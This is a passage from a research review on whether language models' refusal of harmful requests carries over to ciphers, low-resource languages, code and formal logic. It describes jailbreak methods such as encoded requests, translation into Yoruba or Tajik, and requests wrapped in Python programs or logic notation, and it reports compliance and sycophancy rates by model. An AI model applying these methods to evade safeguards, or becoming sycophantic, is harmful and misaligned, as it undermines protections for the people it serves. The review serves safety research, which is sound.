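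Each test used only 100 requests, so the rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 19% for a rate of 11%, and about 20% to 38% for a rate of 28%. Both increases over plain text are still too large to be explained by chance. Li and colleagues also repeated the main test with 200 and 300 requests, and Gemini's rate stayed between 47% and 49%. But the added requests were rewordings of the original 100, so this check shows only that the result does not depend on exact wording.

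HarmBench, another collection of requests, covers a broader range of harms, so it better tests whether the result depends on the choice of requests. With some harmful examples in the prompt, Gemini's rate on HarmBench rose from 1% in plain text to 23% in the cipher. On a subset in which the harm depends on background information supplied with the request, it rose from 15% to 63%. The weak-signal account predicts this larger rise for less obvious harm, but the three fine-tuned models in the same comparison showed no consistent difference of this kind.

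### Why harmful examples had opposite effects

Harmful examples in the prompt raised Gemini's harmful-compliance rate in the cipher but lowered Claude's.

Gemini's increase is the less surprising of the two. In the examples, an assistant answers harmful requests, and a model that learns the cipher from them may also learn to answer such requests. GPT-4 did much the same in the study by Yuan and colleagues. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) found that bad examples on a narrow topic can make models misbehave more broadly, even without fine-tuning. They saw this in four model families, including Gemini.

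For Claude, the harmful examples may have worked as a warning. When the prompt contained only harmless mathematics and general knowledge before the final request, Claude would have had to recognize the harm from that single encoded request. When the prompt already contained several harmful conversations, Claude had more chances to notice what the cipher was for. This explanation requires that Claude can recognize harm in the cipher, and its refusal of 79% of requests in the cipher suggests that it can. Nobody has tested the explanation directly. All the questions in a run shared one block of examples, so a different set might also have changed the result.

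With harmless examples alone, the cipher's effect was about 10 points for Gemini and 28 for Claude. The main version therefore overstates the effect for Gemini and understates it for Claude, which makes Claude look more robust than Gemini, the reverse of the result with harmless examples. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the main version does not fully separate the cipher's effect from that of the harmful examples.

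### Models and their filters

Providers of commercial models may run separate filters that inspect requests and answers. If a filter blocks an encoded request that the model would have answered, the result is not evidence about the model's safety training.

A classifier probably intervened when Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned empty messages with a refusal code. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, such a code means that a classifier stepped in, while the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* adds that the filters on Sonnet 4.5 target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that harmless encoded text can also trigger them. It also notes that Sonnet 4 has different safety measures. The empty messages therefore do not show whether the newer models learned to refuse in ciphers.

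Gemini's results probably reflect the model more directly. *Safety settings*, Google's corresponding guide for Gemini, says that the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, although protections against a few core harms, such as danger to children, always apply. A blocked request also produces an error message instead of an answer, so the refusals Gemini wrote in the cipher must have come from the model. The same reasoning applies to Claude 4 Sonnet's encoded refusals.

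GPT-5.3 Instant's results are harder to interpret. It refused 26% of the harmful requests by replying in the cipher, so it could read at least some of them and respond to the harm, but it also gave many refusals in ordinary English. OpenAI (2026) confirms in its safety report on the model that it also uses safety classifiers, but this does not show which part of the system produced the English refusals. It would help to test whether the model also replies in English to harmless questions written in the cipher, because a general reluctance to use ciphers should affect its replies to harmless and harmful requests alike.

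### Fine-tuning on harmless text alone

Fine-tuning gave Li and colleagues more control over what a model had learned in the cipher and let them study open models without interference from a provider's filter. The plain-text results show whether the training also weakened refusal in general.

Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B complied with no harmful requests in plain text and couldn't perform any tasks in the cipher. After training only on harmless material, it scored 41.7% on MMLU in the cipher and 42.3% in plain text. On GSM8K the scores were 64.3% and 67.0%, and on ARC-Challenge it did slightly better in the cipher. It now complied with 1.7% of the harmful requests in plain text and 40.3% in the cipher. The training lowered its plain-text accuracy by 8 to 15 points but barely weakened its refusal there, so a general loss of refusal can't explain the higher compliance in the cipher.

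The other 60% of the encoded requests drew both refusals and unclear answers. In one run, the model complied with 41% of all encoded requests, refused 10% and gave unclear answers to 49%. Li and colleagues found no decoding failures among these answers, but so many were unclear that the 40.3% rate is weak evidence of how often the model chose to refuse. About four in five of the clear answers were compliant.

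They then added harmful examples in the cipher to the training material. As the share of these examples rose from zero to 20%, harmful compliance in the cipher rose from 40.3% to 79.7%, and the encoded refusals disappeared. In plain text the rate reached only 5.3%, so the new behavior was itself largely tied to the form of the text. GPT-4.1 mini showed more spillover. When 10% of its training examples were harmful, its rate in plain text rose from zero to 13.3%, still far below its 74.3% in the cipher.

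### Harmless requests that match the harmful ones

Most benchmark questions have one correct answer, while the harmful requests ask for instructions or an essay. A model might handle open-ended requests in the cipher better or worse than multiple-choice questions, which would make the comparison between competence and refusal misleading.

Li and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart for each of the 100 harmful requests, with the same subject area, structure and approximate length. For example, a request for an article about trafficking endangered species became a request for one about protecting them. People judged whether each answer was coherent and fulfilled the request. Harmful examples made up a tenth of the training data for all four models in this test.

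| Model | Harmless requests fulfilled, plain text | Harmless requests fulfilled, encoded | Harmful compliance, plain text | Harmful compliance, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 91.7% | 87.3% | 3.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 89.3% | 85.0% | 18.7% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.3% | 83.7% | 3.7% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.0% | 98.3% | 13.3% | 74.3% |

The models lost between 0.7 and 4.4 points on the harmless requests, while their harmful-compliance rates rose by 51 to 64 points. Qwen fulfilled 83.7% of the encoded harmless requests, even though its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.0% in plain text to 4.7% in the cipher. Matching the harmless requests to the harmful ones matters because the GSM8K result alone would suggest that Qwen could hardly read the cipher.

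Larger models, which have more spare capacity, showed the same gap between competence and refusal. Harmful compliance rose from 11% in plain text to 67% in the cipher for Gemma 4 31B, and from 2% to 63% for Llama 3 70B. Neither model's accuracy changed by more than four points on any of the three benchmarks.

The result was much weaker in longer conversations. On a test that spreads a harmful request over three turns, Llama 3 8B trained only on harmless examples complied with 12.67% of requests in plain text and 15.33% in the cipher. When harmful examples made up a fifth of the training material, the rates were 16.67% and 27.67%. Li and colleagues stress that the direction is the same, but the harmless-only model's difference of under three points is weak support for that. The model may have followed long encoded conversations less well, or the plain-text version of the test may already have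 bypassed much of its refusal, leaving less for the cipher to change.

The output format could also have distorted the fine-tuning results. During training, the model learned to write out the plain text of a harmless request before giving its encoded answer, while the harmful examples stayed in the cipher throughout. To check whether this difference created the gap, Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B on harmless material and had them answer directly in both tests. Harmful compliance in the cipher barely changed, from 40.3% to 41.3% for Llama and from 49.3% to 48.7% for Gemma. When the models wrote out the plain text in both tests, they complied much less often, so the size of the gap depends on the format. The prompt-only results do not have this problem because all their examples were in the cipher.

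### Other encodings and damaged text

A result from one letter substitution might depend on some feature of that rule, so Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on two other encodings, one that represents each letter with a pair of characters and one that uses variable-length codes. Harmful compliance rose from 4.7% in plain text to 73.3% with the pairs, and from 11.0% to 66.7% with the variable-length codes. Competence varied between runs by as much as 20 points on ARC-Challenge, much more than with the original cipher, so these models had learned the encodings less reliably.

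Gemini 3 Flash learned an encoding that reverses text from its prompt. In this encoding, its accuracy fell by 6.6 points on MMLU, by 1.6 on GSM8K and not at all on ARC-Challenge, while its harmful-compliance rate rose from 1.0% to 23.3%. Reversal keeps all the original letters, so refusal can weaken even when a text isn't made up entirely of unfamiliar strings.

All these encodings are character-level, which Li and colleagues name as a limitation of their study, so the results may not extend to invented languages or small formal notations.

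In another set of experiments, they deleted, replaced or inserted characters in the encoded text at random, making it gradually harder to recover. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, again with a tenth of harmful training examples.

| Damage rate | GSM8K, deletion | Harmful compliance, deletion | GSM8K, insertion | Harmful compliance, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62.0% | 64.3% | 60.3% | 65.7% |
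| 10% | 52.3% | 54.3% | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| 15% | 41.0% | 52.0% | 35.0% | 58.0% |
| 20% | 18.7% | 18.0% | 10.0% | 60.7% |
| 30% | 2.0% | 5.7% | 0.3% | 45.0% |
| 40% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 36.0% |

As the deletion rate rose, the model's competence and its compliance with harmful requests both fell. At the highest rate, it complied with fewer than 1% of the harmful requests, but only because it could no longer read them.

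Inserted characters had a different effect because they left the original encoded letters in order, so the model could often follow the gist. At the 30% rate, human readers judged 44% of its answers to harmful requests to be at least partly on topic, compared with 40% for the harmless counterparts. The model was thus about as likely to help with a harmful request as with a harmless one, and its understanding of the text limited how much it helped.

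### What the small loss of competence means for overload

Overload does not seem to be the main reason that refusals disappear, since it should also hurt performance on harmless tasks. GPT-4.1 mini fulfilled 98.3% of the encoded harmless requests and complied with 74.3% of the harmful ones. Llama 3 8B, with harmless training only, did about as well on the benchmarks in the cipher as in plain text, but its harmful-compliance rate was more than 38 points higher in the cipher.

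These results are consistent with the overload hypothesis only if recognizing harm fails long before any other ability measurably declines, perhaps because a model must judge a request before it has finished decoding it. That failure would be due more to timing than to a general shortage of computation, which makes this explanation similar to the weak-signal account. Li and colleagues also examined the model's internals and found signs of a late and weak harm signal.

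If a model fails to refuse in a cipher because decoding overloads it, refusal should return as practice makes decoding easier. In a representative run with Llama 3 8B, harmful compliance in the cipher instead rose along with competence and then stayed high. However, this run included harmful training examples, which may have offset any return of refusal by teaching the model to comply.

The damaged text is a weak test of overload, which predicts that harder decoding will reduce refusals. Damage makes decoding harder, and it never raised harmful compliance by more than a point, but the model probably had few refusals to lose. In a run without damage, the same kind of model refused only 3% of the encoded requests. Repeating the damage tests on the model with harmless-only training, which still refused some requests, would be more informative.

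### Sycophancy and stereotypes in the cipher

Besides safety training, developers also try to reduce sycophancy (agreeing with a user regardless of the facts) and stereotyped answers. If these behaviors also get worse in a cipher, the cause is unlikely to be specific to refusal.

Li and colleagues tested sycophancy and stereotyping in Gemini 3 Flash, which learned the cipher from its prompt, and in the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini. In the sycophancy test, the user expresses an opinion that conflicts with the reference answer. In the stereotype test, a question describes two people, such as a janitor and a professor, and asks which of them did better in high school. The text supports neither choice, so the correct answer is that one can't tell.

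| Behavior | Model | Plain text | Encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sided with the user | Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 68.7% |
| Sided with the user | GPT-4.1 mini | 56.0% | 70.3% |
| Chose the stereotyped answer | Gemini 3 Flash | 2.0% | 15.7% |
| Chose the stereotyped answer | GPT-4.1 mini | 7.3% | 28.7% |

The sycophancy result is hard to explain as confusion. A model that understood less and guessed between two positions would move toward 50%, and both models moved away from it. The stereotype result is more ambiguous. Each question has three answers, so a model that guessed at random would choose the stereotyped one about a third of the time. A rise toward that level could come from stereotyping or from misreading the question. Comparing how often the models chose the stereotyped person and the other person would distinguish these explanations, because guessing should increase both choices equally.

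Both tests also used the version with harmful examples in the prompt or the training material. Afonin and colleagues found that such examples can make a model misbehave more broadly, so they may account for part of the rise in sycophancy and stereotyping. Repeating the tests with only harmless examples would show how much of the rise the harmful ones explain, as it did for refusal.

### Sycophancy in other languages

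Natural languages are another way to test whether trained behavior other than refusal carries over to new forms of text. The results are mixed, partly because changing the language can also change the cultural setting and how well the model understands the question.

The largest increases come from Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*. They translated prompts into 38 languages and measured whether six open models assigned higher probability to an answer that agreed with the user or one that did not. In five languages with very little training data, including Khmer and Lao, the models preferred the agreeing answer 11.1 to 36.4 percentage points more often than in well-covered languages. Gemma 3 12B and Sarvam-M, which had extra training in languages such as Hindi, showed almost no increase in languages with a moderate amount of training data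 but a sharp one in those five.

This pattern fits the idea that trained behavior extends only as far as the training data. But the method does not require a model to understand the prompt. A model that can't read Lao will still assign a higher probability to one of two Lao sentences, perhaps because agreement is more common in text. The increase may therefore come partly from lower competence and partly from lower resistance to the user.

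Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, measure competence separately from yielding to objections, much as Li and colleagues separate competence from refusal. They asked 100 questions from each of two collections in six widely spoken languages, recorded whether the model was right, and tested whether it changed its answer when the user objected. On one collection, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 70% of questions correctly in English and 60% in Japanese, but it gave up 64% of its correct answers in English and 10% in Japanese. GPT-5.4 mini gave up between 14% and 30% of its correct answers, depending on the language and the collection, with no consistent disadvantage outside English.

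Qwen's result is the opposite of what we would expect if resistance to pressure were strongest in the language with the most training data. One possible reason is that training also teaches models to be agreeable, and does so most strongly in English. Sycophancy might then be the trained behavior that fails to carry over to other languages. The study does not contradict the results for Khmer and Lao, because all six languages it tested are well represented in training data.

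Cultural content may affect sycophancy more than language does. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (2026) reports more sycophancy in Hindi than in English for four models, with a statistically significant difference in three. In a further check on one model, literal translations of the English prompts produced about as much sycophancy as the originals, and sycophancy increased only when the content was adapted to an Indian setting. This suggests that changing the language alone had little effect, though the uncertainty was large. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, also found differences between languages in three older commercial models, along with patterns they describe as cultural.

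Even a clear change in behavior is not necessarily a failure. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that four of seven models were less likely to explicitly contradict a user's factual error in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba than in English. According to the study, many speakers of these languages communicate less directly, so a model that corrects them more gently may have learned how people disagree in that language.

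## Refusal in natural languages with little training data

Low-resource languages are the closest natural counterpart to an encoding learned from a prompt. Safety training has hardly covered either, but pretraining included the languages, so refusal should carry over more easily to Yoruba than to a cipher the model has just learned. Since 2023, researchers have found large gaps in refusal between English and low-resource languages. The strongest commercial models now give harmful answers at nearly the same rate in both, though several still refuse less often in low-resource languages.

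### The first tests

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful English requests from AdvBench into other languages. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but nearly half in Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It complied with about 79% in at least one of several low-resource languages. GPT-4 complied less often in Hmong and Guarani than in Zulu, but only because it gave many more unclear answers.

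In 2024, Deng and colleagues published MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in English with human translations into nine other languages. Models of that time gave significantly more unsafe answers in languages with less training data, according to *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026). The low-resource languages in MultiJail were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

### Small open models

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, gave 572 harmful requests in 14 languages to three small open models. They translated the answers back into English and used a classifier to identify refusals. The table shows the share of requests each model did not refuse in six of the languages.

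| Model | English | Polish | Thai | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 9.1% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 12.4% | 21.0% | 22.2% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 2.4% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the set. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) therefore added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested Qwen2.5 14B. The model failed to refuse 4.9% of the requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. It failed more often in languages with less data and fewer language tools, not in those with fewer speakers. Tajik has more native speakers than Belarusian (8.4 million compared with 5.1 million), but it is in class 1 on a common 0-to-5 scale of language resources, while Belarusian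 is in class 3.

Neither study shows how the models treated harmless requests in the same languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested both harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages, on the same three models as Wang and colleagues. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven with a moderate amount of data, and 43.9% in six low-resource languages. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource group. A model that understood nothing would refuse harmful and harmless requests about equally often, so these models must have recognized at least some of the harm.

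### Failing to refuse is not the same as helping

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts models' responses to harmful requests into harmful answers, explicit refusals and deflections, which are off-topic or confused answers. A garbled reply to a harmful request in Yoruba, for example, would count as a deflection because it neither refuses nor helps. The paper tests English and seven African languages, but its overall averages leave out isiXhosa.

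For GPT-3.5, the measured effect of switching languages depends heavily on how answers are scored. Its refusal rate fell from 56.3% in English to 17.8% in the African languages. If every answer other than a refusal counted as compliance, the compliance rate would have nearly doubled, from 44% to 82%. But the share of harmful answers hardly changed, at 39.9% in English and 38.1% in the African languages, because deflections replaced nearly all the lost refusals.

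Scoring may also explain why two results for Llama 3.1 8B seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues found that it almost stopped refusing in Yoruba. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports a harmful-compliance rate 23 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English and attributes the drop to poor comprehension. Both results can be right if most of the model's Yoruba answers were neither refusals nor usable. That seems likely, because Llama writes African languages very badly. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model score the language quality of Llama's answers, which averaged 8.4 out of 100 in ten African languages and 74.1 in English.

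Poor comprehension does not explain every gap between languages. In the same red-teaming study, GPT-4o mini's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba.

An answer that a judge marks as harmful may still be of little use to someone who wants to do harm. In their cipher study, Huang and colleagues checked whether the content of an answer would work, but the language studies mostly check only whether an answer does what the user requested. Their rates are therefore a better measure of a model's willingness to answer than of how dangerous its answers are.

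### Recent commercial models

Lee and colleagues repeated the MultiJail test with 13 models from 2025 and 2026, collecting 81,900 answers. The unsafe rate was 24.5% in the low-resource languages and 22.2% in the high-resource ones. Most of this difference came from Llama 3.1 8B (a gap of 17.4 points), EXAONE 3.5 7.8B (9.4) and Mistral Large 3 (8.8). For GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was less than half a point. Lee and colleagues report a gap of 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro, although they also write that all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within one point.

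MultiJail has been public since 2024, so developers may have tested or trained their models on it. On the newer TukaBench, refusals across 16 models fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in the African languages, while harmful answers rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%.

| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, African languages | Refusals, English | Refusals, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
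| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 23.5% | 79.0% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 90.7% | 83.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 80.7% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 76.0% | 53.6% |

Claude Opus 4.8 refused about as often in the African languages as in English. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused much less often but rarely gave a harmful answer, because it deflected 44% of the requests. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same developer as Opus, still had a large gap between its refusal rates in English and in the African languages. Akinode and colleagues removed some requests that GPT-5.2 easily refused, so the requests are not equally hard for every model.

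A high refusal rate could also come from general caution about unfamiliar languages. TukaBench includes harmless requests worded to resemble harmful ones, such as asking how to get an edge in an online exam instead of how to cheat in it. In English, Opus refused 94% of the translated benchmark's harmful requests and 46% of these harmless ones. In Yoruba, it refused 85% and 32%, so it distinguished between them about as well as in English. Haiku refused 98% and 41% in English but 20% and 15% in Yoruba, where it barely distinguished between them.

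The more recent AfriGuard shows a similar divide between strong and weak models. Its safety score measures how models handle both harmful and harmless requests. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 in the African languages and 98.8 in English, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 and 76.0. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, is from the same family as Luna and may have favored it, but probably not by enough to explain so large a difference.

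Switching languages can also make models more cautious. On Lee and colleagues' own set of requests about weapons, terrorism and crime, 14 models scored about 10 points lower for harmfulness in Korean than in English, on a scale from 0 to 100. Many of these requests used tactics such as role-play to get around refusal. Without these tactics, closed models were only slightly less harmful in Korean than in English, and open models were more harmful in Korean. Part of the apparent caution may therefore be due to the tactics working less well in translation.

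### Weak comprehension

The clearest evidence of weak comprehension is that Claude Opus 4.8 deflected 39% of the harmless requests in Yoruba, compared with 16% in English. It probably also deflected many harmful Yoruba requests because it understood them poorly, rather than because it judged them harmful.

The writing system also matters. Amharic has about as much training data as Hausa, but models deflected far more often in Amharic. On the TukaBench requests that people wrote about African settings, GPT-5.2 deflected about 31% of the time in Amharic and 8% in Hausa. Akinode and colleagues suspect the cause is the Ge'ez script, which models split into many more tokens than Latin script. An encoding that breaks words into unfamiliar strings could have a similar effect.

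If weak comprehension suppresses refusal, making a request easier to understand should increase refusals. Akinode and colleagues tested this by mixing English words into the African-language requests, as many bilingual speakers do. For Claude Haiku 4.5, deflections fell by 15.4 percentage points on average and harmful answers by 7.9, so refusals rose by about 23 points. This supports the comprehension explanation, but the English words may also have triggered refusal directly because they resemble safety training text.

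On the Amharic requests about African settings, the newer Grok-4.3 deflected about 27%, compared with about 50% for Grok-3. It refused about 17 percentage points more often than Grok-3 and gave harmful answers about 5 points more often. Better comprehension seems to have led mostly to more refusals in this case, though the two models also differ in their safety training.

### Missing safety data

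Researchers can test whether a lack of safety data weakens refusal by comparing languages that a model understands equally well but in which it refuses at different rates. Hausa and Swahili nearly meet these conditions. Native speakers classified 250 answers from five models in each language. They marked 9.6% of the Hausa answers and 9.2% of the Swahili answers as deflections, which suggests that the models understood the two languages about equally well. Yet they marked 47.6% of the Hausa answers as harmful, compared with 29.2% of the Swahili answers.

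Something other than comprehension may therefore weaken refusal in Hausa, but it isn't clear that safety data is responsible. Onuoha and colleagues found gaps in the public safety data for both Hausa and Swahili. Developers may have paid more attention to Swahili because it was in MultiJail, and they may also have private data. Alternatively, the Hausa raters may have defined harm more broadly, since different people rated each language.

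Llama's results in Japanese also suggest that more pretraining data does not always lead to more refusal. Aziz and colleagues class Japanese as a high-resource language because it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text. Thai makes up less than 1%, but Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 25.0% of the requests in Japanese and only 10.0% in Thai. Developers choose which languages to include in safety training, and their choices may not follow the amount of web text in each language.

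AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, an open model with extra training in African languages, could often identify a harmful request when asked to, but did not reliably act on that ability when answering one. When Azime and colleagues asked it to label requests as safe or unsafe, it scored 90.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed harm and false alarms. Its own answers to the requests scored only 55.1 for safety, compared with 77.4 in English. Poor writing may also have lowered the score for its answers.

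### Literal translations and local settings

Most tests translate requests written by English speakers, and these requests often mention American or European institutions. Hausa or Twi speakers might phrase the same harmful request quite differently. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) compared literal translations with culturally adapted versions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, using four models with seven or eight billion parameters.

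The researchers calculated how likely each model was to produce a standard refusal phrase in English or the language of the request, rather than scoring whole answers. The average probability was 1.05% for literal translations and 1.15% for adapted ones, so adaptation made almost no difference. However, this measure misses refusals that use other wording or an unexpected language. Native speakers who read the outputs reported that Qwen2.5 sometimes answered Twi requests in French, Wolof or Yoruba, and that AfriqueQwen copied Twi prompts or added Bible verses. But Mistral answered a harmful request in fluent Swahili, which poor comprehension cannot explain.

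In TukaBench, by contrast, adapted requests drew more harmful answers than literal translations did. Adaptation also raised the rate of harmful answers in English, so the increase was not mainly an effect of language. For GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 1% to 7% in English and from about 3% to 11% in the African languages. For Claude Opus 4.8, it rose from 2% to 11% in English and from about 4% to 8% in the African languages. The adapted requests contain more local detail and are not exact equivalents of the originals, so they may have been harder to recognize as harmful in any language.

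### Translation and judging errors

Researchers can introduce errors when they translate a request, translate the answer back or judge it. If a mistranslation makes a harmful request harmless, a model that answers it will appear to have complied with the harmful one. Wang and colleagues checked their machine translations by translating them back into English and comparing the meaning with the original. On a similarity scale that usually runs from 0 to 100, Dutch scored 91.4 and Yoruba 72.4. Some of the Yoruba requests may therefore have lost their harmful meaning, though probably too few to explain a non-refusal rate of 82.9%.

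Ivanova reviewed the translations by hand, relying on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian because no native speakers of the three added languages took part. Confidence was lowest for Bashkir, so its rate of 87.9% is less certain than the 24.7% for Belarusian.

A larger problem is that automatic judges often disagree with native speakers. For TukaBench, three native speakers per language labeled answers as harmful, refused or deflected. The automatic judge, GPT-4.1, matched their majority label only 65.1% of the time, ranging from 79.8% in Swahili to 57.0% in Amharic. Newer judges did only slightly better, with Gemini 3.5 at 69.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 68.2%. Aziz and colleagues report 92.5% agreement for their judge, but it only had to decide whether an answer was a refusal, which is easier than also separating harmful answers from confused ones.

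The automatic judge may have missed many harmful answers. Native speakers of six languages marked 25.7% of GPT-5.2's answers to a sample of 50 requests as harmful, while the judge marked an average of less than 13% as harmful in those languages in every part of the benchmark. The sample may have contained unusually difficult requests, but the difference is large enough to make the low rates for commercial models uncertain. The native speakers did not rate any English answers, so it is also unclear whether the judge missed as many in English, and therefore how much the true gap between languages has narrowed.

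### How far the comparison with new encodings goes

Tests in natural languages show that refusal can extend well beyond the languages that dominate safety training. However, a model may have seen Swahili laws and crime reports in pretraining and learned from them which Swahili words are associated with harm, so these tests cannot show that refusal extends to a form of text the model has never seen.

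The available figures suggest that ciphers weaken refusal more than low-resource languages do. The gap between low- and high-resource languages on MultiJail was close to zero for the recent Claude models and 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro. In Li and colleagues' cipher, harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points for both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet, even when the prompt had only harmless examples. This comparison is rough because the models and requests differ.

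Natural languages are also less suitable than ciphers for separating the causes of a failure. A language with little pretraining data usually has little safety data too, and models understand it poorly, so the three problems tend to occur together. With a cipher, researchers can avoid this by choosing a new rule that the model can easily decode. They can also keep the original request, including its cultural setting, and decode the answer exactly instead of relying on a translator.

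Tajik may offer a way to connect the two kinds of test. Speakers of Tajik and Persian can largely understand each other, but Tajik uses Cyrillic letters and Persian uses Arabic ones. Qwen2.5 14B failed to refuse 92.0% of the requests in Tajik, and Ivanova did not test it in Persian. If the model refuses reliably in Persian, researchers could give it the same requests in Persian written with Cyrillic letters and then in a made-up alphabet, along with harmless requests to check comprehension. If the refusals disappeared with the Cyrillic letters, that would suggest the script is a cause, since the words would still be Persian. The made-up alphabet would show how the model responds when even the letters were absent from pretraining.

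## Refusal in code, formal logic and small invented notations

A cipher or an invented alphabet changes the symbols in a request but keeps its words and their order. Code, logic and other formal notations change the structure of the request, and models often comply with harmful requests written in them. This seems to be partly because the notation changes what task the model appears to be given. Nearly all the tests use notations that models had already learned in pretraining, so there is little evidence about notations invented for a prompt.

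### How a notation differs from a cipher

Here is a harmless request as a sentence, and then as a record in an invented recipe notation:

> How long do I boil two eggs so that the yolks stay soft?

> dish: egg x2 | method: boil | yolk: soft | time: ?

The record turns the question into a row of fields, whereas a one-letter shift would leave it a question. The record also appears to set a different task, since it looks like a form to fill in rather than a request for help. The natural answer changes too, from a sentence of advice to "6m". Any of these changes might affect refusal. In safety training, most examples show someone asking for something and an assistant declining in a sentence or two, and a blank field has no obvious place for such a sentence.

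The egg record is in one respect easier to read than a cipher, because "egg" and "boil" are still there, but it is harder to measure how well a model understands it. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) point out in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* that decrypting a text should always yield one exact string, while judging a translation can be subjective. Researchers testing the egg record would instead have to check whether a model responds sensibly.

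### Requests written as code

*CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) turned 520 harmful requests into unfinished Python programs and had eight models of the time complete them. The request stayed readable in one version of the programs, was split into separate words in another, and looked even less like ordinary text in a third. The table shows harmful-compliance rates for five of the models and the average for all eight.

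| Model | Readable request | Separate words | Least like ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-4-1106 | 12% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude 2 | 24% | 36% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33% | 88% | 54% |
| Llama 2 70B | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| Average of all eight | 51% | 68% | 78% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that refusal weakens as the input moves further from natural language, as mismatched generalization predicts. The averages fit this, but only three of the eight models, Claude 2 and two versions of GPT-4, complied more at each step. Both Llama 2 models complied less in the last version than in the one before. Ren and colleagues noticed that smaller models often misread this last version and took the first word for the whole request. They did not test harmless requests in the same programs, so it is unclear how much of the drop in compliance came from misreading.

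The readable version also serves as a control for framing, because the request is still in ordinary English and only its setting has changed. GPT-3.5 complied with 94% of these requests, so the setting was enough to remove nearly all its refusals. The setting had much less effect on GPT-4-1106 and Claude 2. Neither model complied with any of 50 plain-text requests, even when an unrelated sorting program came first, so the presence of code made no difference by itself. They complied more often when they had to complete a program that contained the request.

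The programming language also mattered. Claude 2 complied with 24% of readable requests in Python, 72% in C++ and 74% in Go. Ren and colleagues suggest that refusal carries over less well to languages that are rarer in training data. That could explain the result for Go but not for C++, which they count among the popular languages.

Newer models resist this method much better. In *CodeMimicry*, Liang, Huang and Chen (2026) repeated it on eight models from 2024 and 2025 and found an average success rate of 28.25%, with 6% for GPT-5 chat and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Another code-based method from 2024, which also enciphers the request, still averaged 85% on the same models, so the lower rates do not show that refusal now extends to code in general. Developers may have trained their models to recognize the method of Ren and colleagues in particular.

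Liang and colleagues also measured how much the text around the code affects compliance. With their own method, GPT-4o complied with 90% of requests when the code came with full instructions and 36% when the code came alone. Some of those instructions explicitly discouraged refusal, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about the effect of the code itself.

### Requests written as logic or mathematics

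First-order logic is a notation for stating facts exactly, with named properties, variables and symbols for words such as "every" and "and". For example, "every cake with flour needs an oven" becomes

∀x (Cake(x) ∧ HasFlour(x) → NeedsOven(x))

or "for every x, if x is a cake and x has flour, then x needs an oven." Models know this notation from pretraining.

*Logic Jailbreak* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 100 harmful requests, each written in plain text and in formal logic. A language model translated the requests into logic, and specialists in logic or linguistics corrected the translations. With GPT-4 as the judge, the average harmful-compliance rate rose from 1.3% in plain text to 41.8% in logic. A Llama model judged 63.7% of the answers to the logical versions harmful, and 70.0% contained no stock refusal phrase. Since GPT-4 judged far fewer than 70.0% harmful,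 many of the answers that did not refuse may have been of little help.

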